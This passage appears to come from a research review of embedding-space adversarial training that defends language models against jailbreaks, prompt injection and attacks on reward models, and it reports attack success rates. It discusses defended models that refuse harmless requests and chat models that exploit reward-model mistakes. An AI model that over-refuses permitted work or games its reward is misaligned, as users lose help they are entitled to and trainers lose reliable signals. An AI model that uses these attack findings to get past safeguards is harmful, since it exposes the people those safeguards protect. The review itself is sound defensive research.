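Adversarial training on embeddings takes less compute and still protected models against attacks written in real text. On Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, PAIR succeeded on 40% of the test requests after R2D2 and on 10% after CAT. No attack in the main tests succeeded against Phi-3-Mini, a smaller model, after CAPO training. However, those tests used only 40 requests, so a true success rate of 7% could have produced no successes.

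The perturbations are necessary for this protection. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a model with CAPO's loss but no perturbation, it became no more robust. Training with one search step gave about as much robustness as training with ten, but the resulting model was slightly less useful than the one trained with ten.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from only four models, so it is weak evidence that continuous attacks can replace GCG as a test, which would save compute.

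### Models that refuse too much

A model can resist every jailbreak by refusing every request. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and it had learned to refuse requests phrased that way. It also answered some harmful requests when they were phrased politely. Commonly used tests of knowledge miss this problem because testers usually run them without the chat format in which the model refuses.

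To detect excessive refusal, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless commands in the style of the harmful ones. *MixAT* (2025) later reported that the model trained with R2D2 answered 30% of these and the model trained with CAT answered 97.5%. But on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed for the same purpose, the CAT model answered only 51%, while the undefended model answered 99%. The 40 commands were too easy to show how much less useful CAT had made the model.

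### Searching around a rewritten request

CAT's perturbations all start from the original harmful request, so they may never come near a persuasive rewriting of it. MixAT moves the starting point. If R(x) is the set of rewritten versions of x, the search covers

{x′ + δ : x′ in R(x), ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

MixAT perturbs a rewritten request in half of the batches and the original request in the other half. This resembles GAT, which also runs a gradient search from altered text, but MixAT is not designed to start its search near a decision boundary.

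The next table compares the methods on 40 harmful requests. An attacker succeeds on a request if any test gets a harmful answer. The tests include GCG, PAIR and several other attacks. The last three columns give the share of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Attacked: no defence | CAT | MixAT | Harmless: no defence | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
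| Llama-3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

CAT looks much weaker here than in its own tests because the attacker can choose among several methods. Against Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, GCG succeeded on only 7.5% of requests, but PAIR succeeded on 70%. MixAT's gains are far larger than the sampling error of about six points. However, three of its four models refused more than half of the harmless requests, which makes them hard to use.

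Training Zephyr on rewritten requests alone cut the success rate of the rewriting attack used in training from 87.5% to 2.5%, but GCG still succeeded on 55% of requests. When training used rewritten requests and perturbed original requests in separate batches, at least one attack succeeded on 22.5% of requests. Combining rewriting and perturbation in the same example reduced this to 15%, a difference of only three requests.

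Training Zephyr cost about $11 with MixAT and about $20 with CAT. MixAT was cheaper because it stopped after 300 updates instead of 760, even though each update took about 50% longer. Adding GCG texts to 10% of the training mix cut the share of vulnerable requests from 15% to 7.5%, but raised the cost on comparable hardware from about $11 to $80.

MixAT also offers a warning for methods that generate their texts once, as GAT does. When its developers made all the adversarial examples with the original model, the share of vulnerable requests roughly doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. (The first figure is one request lower than in the table.)

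### A theory of why shifted vectors help

These results show that continuous adversarial training can protect against text attacks, but not why. Fu and Wang (2026) studied this question in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

Their model predicts the output for a new input from examples in its prompt. Each prompt has a hidden rule w, a random list of weights. The prompt contains N inputs x_i with their outputs y_i = w · x_i, followed by a query x_q, and the model should predict w · x_q. It has one attention layer without the usual softmax, which makes it a linear transformer. An embedding matrix W first turns each input x_i into W x_i, much as a language model turns tokens into vectors.

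Training and testing use different attacks:

- During training, the attacker shifts the embedding of every example by up to ε.
- In the test, the attacker changes the inputs themselves, by up to ρ each, and only in the last M examples. This stands for text added to a prompt.

Fu and Wang could not solve the training problem exactly, so they found the exact minimum of an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead.

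The solution is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and many examples. The embedding then just multiplies each input by a number σ, and the trained model predicts approximately

σ² / (σ² + ε²) × w x_q.

Without perturbations, ε is 0 and the prediction is correct. If ε equals σ, the prediction is half the correct value, and any change the attacker makes to the examples has half its former effect. The training weakens the model's response to all of its input, including attacks.

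With more dimensions, the result depends on the singular values of W, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Writing them as σ_i and the smallest as σ_min, Fu and Wang proved that the error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σ σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

where O(·) hides constant factors. The bound rises with the number of altered examples M and the size of the changes ρ. It falls as the training radius ε grows, which is the link between shifted embeddings and robustness to altered inputs.

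The bound is also better when the embedding matrix has more even singular values. The table compares a matrix with singular values 3 and 1 to one with 2 and 2, giving for each the fraction in the middle of the bound, Σ σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

| Singular values | ε = 0 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 82 | 41 | 1.0 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Both matrices have the same average stretch, but the uneven one has a much higher bound unless the perturbations are large.

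However, a falling upper limit does not prove that the error itself falls, and the second term, O(1), remains no matter how large ε becomes. In the one-dimensional case, a huge ε makes the model predict almost zero for every input. An attacker cannot change that prediction, but the model is useless, like a chat model that refuses every request. The theory therefore explains why perturbing embeddings can make a model harder to influence, but not how a model could refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

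A linear model that does regression is also very different from a chat model with dozens of nonlinear layers. Fu and Wang argue that the two models embed their inputs in a similar way and that the two kinds of training have similar goals. These arguments are reasons to test the theory's predictions on real models, which Fu and Wang did.

### Does evening out the embedding matrix help?

Fu and Wang added a penalty on uneven singular values to CAT's loss:

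β Σ (σ_i − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength. For singular values of 3 and 1, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and for 2 and 2 it is 0.

They trained six chat models with and without the penalty and attacked each with 100 harmful requests, five times per request. Utility is how often a judge model preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's answer on ordinary instructions, adjusted for length. The middle columns average the success rates of all six attacks, including GCG.

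| Model | GCG: CAT | GCG: with penalty | Six attacks: CAT | Six attacks: with penalty | Utility: CAT | Utility: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 36.66 | 65.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 15.76 | 29.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 67.51 | 65.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 45.71 | 29.74 |
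| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 77.07 | 74.06 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 41.75 | 40.37 |

Llama-2 has the clearest gain, as the average success rate of attacks on it fell by more than half with a small loss of utility. Vicuna became much more useful but easier to attack, and PAIR's success rate on it rose from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-3.1 lost a third of its utility without becoming more robust on average. Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty gives a better balance between robustness and utility, but this holds for only some of the models.

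It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the gains. Fu and Wang multiplied the adversarial part of the loss by 0.5 for CAT and by 0.1 for their own method. A lower weight should make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. The lower weight would not explain why Llama-2 became more robust.

Varying the penalty's strength, β, did little to settle the question because the results barely depended on it. As β rose from 0.2 to 1.0, GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5 stayed between 14% and 19% with no clear trend. On Vicuna, it stayed between 12% and 17% except at β = 0.6, where it jumped to 30%.

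Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, cancels the effect of β by rescaling gradients. This rescaling cancels changes in the gradient's overall size but not in the balance between its parts, so the explanation works only for weights where the penalty supplies nearly all the gradient. A run with an adversarial weight of 0.1 and no penalty would show what the penalty adds. The extra calculation lengthened training by 9% to 36%.

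### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over the training examples, so a few requests that remain easy to attack have little influence. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a weighted average. Its method, WARDEN, uses the weights that maximize the loss, subject to a limit on their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights.

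WARDEN gives an example with loss L a weight proportional to exp(L / τ), where τ controls how strongly it favours hard examples. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, τ = 10 gives weights of 45% and 55%, while τ = 1 gives 12% and 88%. In the more effective version, WARDEN recalculates τ for every batch.

WARDEN improved CAPO the most. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the average attack success rate across four tests from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of the 40 harmless commands. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless commands that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Some of the added robustness on Zephyr therefore probably comes from the model refusing more commands in general, whether harmful or not.

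When the baseline was already strong, little improvement could be measured. For MixAT on Llama-3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 3.1% to 1.3%, or from five successes to two in 160 attempts. The four tests also leave out PAIR and the other automatic rewriting attacks that worked best against CAT in MixAT's comparison.

The benefit of this weighting is fragile. When WARDEN's main setting was fixed during training, attacks on Mistral succeeded 53.6% of the time, which was worse than with plain CAPO. GAIRAT, which also gave hard examples more weight, lost its advantage on images when attackers rescaled the model's scores. Zhang and colleagues do not report a similar check for WARDEN.

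### Searching with a smaller copy of the model

The search for perturbations still takes the most computation in continuous adversarial training. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation for latent adversarial training, which perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the input embeddings. In their set-up, an eight-step search accounts for about two-thirds of the total computation.

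Their method saves computation in two places:

1. It runs the search on a pruned copy of the model. The copy lacks a quarter of the units in the network's feed-forward layers, chosen because their activations and gradients on a sample of texts were smallest when multiplied together. The full model then trains on the perturbations found with the copy.
2. It freezes the model and trains only a small correction to the vectors in one layer, restricted to a few directions. This involves about 0.01% as many parameters as the model has.

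He et al. tested the method on generative models that they had turned into classifiers, so the results do not show how well it would work for open-ended answers. The attacker added text to IMDB film reviews. The table compares the method with full latent adversarial training.

| Model | Computation per update | GCG succeeds: full method | GCG succeeds: cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16% | 2% | 15% |
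| Qwen2.5-3B | −41% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia-1.4B | −31% | 14% | 33% |

On average, the method needs 29.6% less computation per update, but the GCG attack succeeds about two to seven times as often. The method also uses 57% to 74% less memory, which may matter more to a developer with one graphics card.

Robustness depends heavily on which units are removed and how many. On Pythia, GCG succeeded on 26% of reviews without pruning and on 33% with it. The success rate rose to 95% when He and colleagues removed a random quarter of the units instead, and to 89% when they removed half by their own rule. A perturbation that harms a badly pruned copy apparently has little effect on the full model, so training on it provides little protection.

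### Instructions hidden in data

Chat models increasingly work as agents that read web pages, emails and files. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in one of these texts, hoping that the agent will follow it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not address this problem, because the user is innocent and the request is ordinary.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, tried continuous training as a defence that needs little compute. They inserted ten adjustable vectors into each hidden instruction and optimised them for five or ten steps to make Llama-3.1-8B more likely to obey it. They then trained the model to prefer the answer to the user's real request. They tried three positions for the vectors with each step count, giving six configurations. The baseline model was trained on fixed, simple injections, with no search.

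| Training | Injections that succeed | MMLU-Pro score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at random positions, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Vectors at random positions, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% |

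None of the six did better than fixed text. Ten steps always gave more security than five, but greatly lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

This is a setback for continuous training, but the test could not have shown its main potential benefit, which is robustness to attackers who adapt their injections to the model. All the figures come from fixed injections, which resemble the baseline's training texts. Against adaptive attackers, the same baseline failed on 85% to 95% of attempts. Chen and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks on the six configurations, so a defence that lost on the fixed test could still have done much better against them. They also added new vectors, whereas CAT shifts the vectors of existing words by a limited distance.

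They then trained on real text, making up to 240 attempts to find a strong injection for each example. With the baseline's training loss, the success rates of three adaptive attacks fell to between 24% and 32%. Their new loss lowered the rates further, to between 7% and 12%. It keeps the model close to how the original model behaves on the text without the injection, whereas the old loss kept it close to how the original behaves on the text with the injection, which is to obey it.

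The text search took 18 hours on 16 graphics cards, but others can reuse its results. Chen and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the saved injections in seven hours on eight cards. The three adaptive attacks then succeeded 2% to 13% of the time, compared with 90% to 94% against the baseline. Unlike MixAT's fixed examples, these texts remained useful on a model they were not made for. But with the old loss, the strongest attack succeeded 61% of the time, so the result depends on the loss as well as the texts.

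### Models that score text

Some language models output a score instead of an answer. Retrievers find passages that match a search query, rerankers put them in order, and reward models rate a chat model's answers during its training. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that failure is easy to define for all three. An attack succeeds if it makes a bad text score higher than a good one, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful.

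They trained separate versions of each kind of model with one-step PGD on the embeddings, altered words or characters, inserted text, and a combination of these. They tested every version against several attacks, two of which appear in the table. In the first, HotFlip replaces tokens in a bad text until the attack succeeds. In the second, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises.

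| Model and training | HotFlip succeeds | Average edits | Inserted sentence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker, ordinary | 97.9% | 62 | 21.1% |
| Reranker, PGD | 97.6% | 76 | 20.1% |
| Reranker, inserted text | 100% | 52 | 0.2% |
| Reranker, combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.3% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 95.3% | 94 | 2.3% |
| Reward model, PGD | 92.7% | 123 | 2.0% |
| Reward model, inserted text | 92.0% | 142 | 0.03% |
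| Reward model, combined | 64.7% | 272 | 0.03% |

PGD training on the embeddings made HotFlip attacks somewhat harder but did almost nothing against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that weakness but left the reranker slightly easier to attack with HotFlip. Protection therefore transferred poorly between attacks that change words and attacks that add text, which is a problem for generative models because their attackers can do both. Combined training gave the broadest protection, although training on one attack alone sometimes worked better against that attack.

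The defences did not much reduce the models' performance on their ordinary tasks. PGD raised the retriever's average score on search tests from 57.0 to 58.1 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2. These gains fit the early results on classifiers, where small perturbations of the embeddings improved accuracy on unaltered text. The reward model's accuracy stayed at 63.3% with PGD and fell to 62.9% with combined training.

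A more robust reward model can also improve the chat model that learns from it. Training rewards the chat model for answers that the reward model scores highly, so the chat model tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model that had received combined training. In one setting, a judge model preferred the second copy's answers in 46% of comparisons and the first's in 40%, with ties in the rest. The second copy also drifted less from its starting point. The improvement is modest, but it was achieved against an "attacker", the chat model itself, that adapts throughout training.

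Most of the attacks on scoring models succeeded because Tamber and colleagues gave the attacker a large budget of up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidate texts in each. They warn that smaller budgets make defences look stronger than they are. HotFlip, for example, succeeded every time against the retriever, with an average of 16 edits after ordinary training and 24 after combined training. A test that stopped at 20 edits could have made combined training look like a strong defence.
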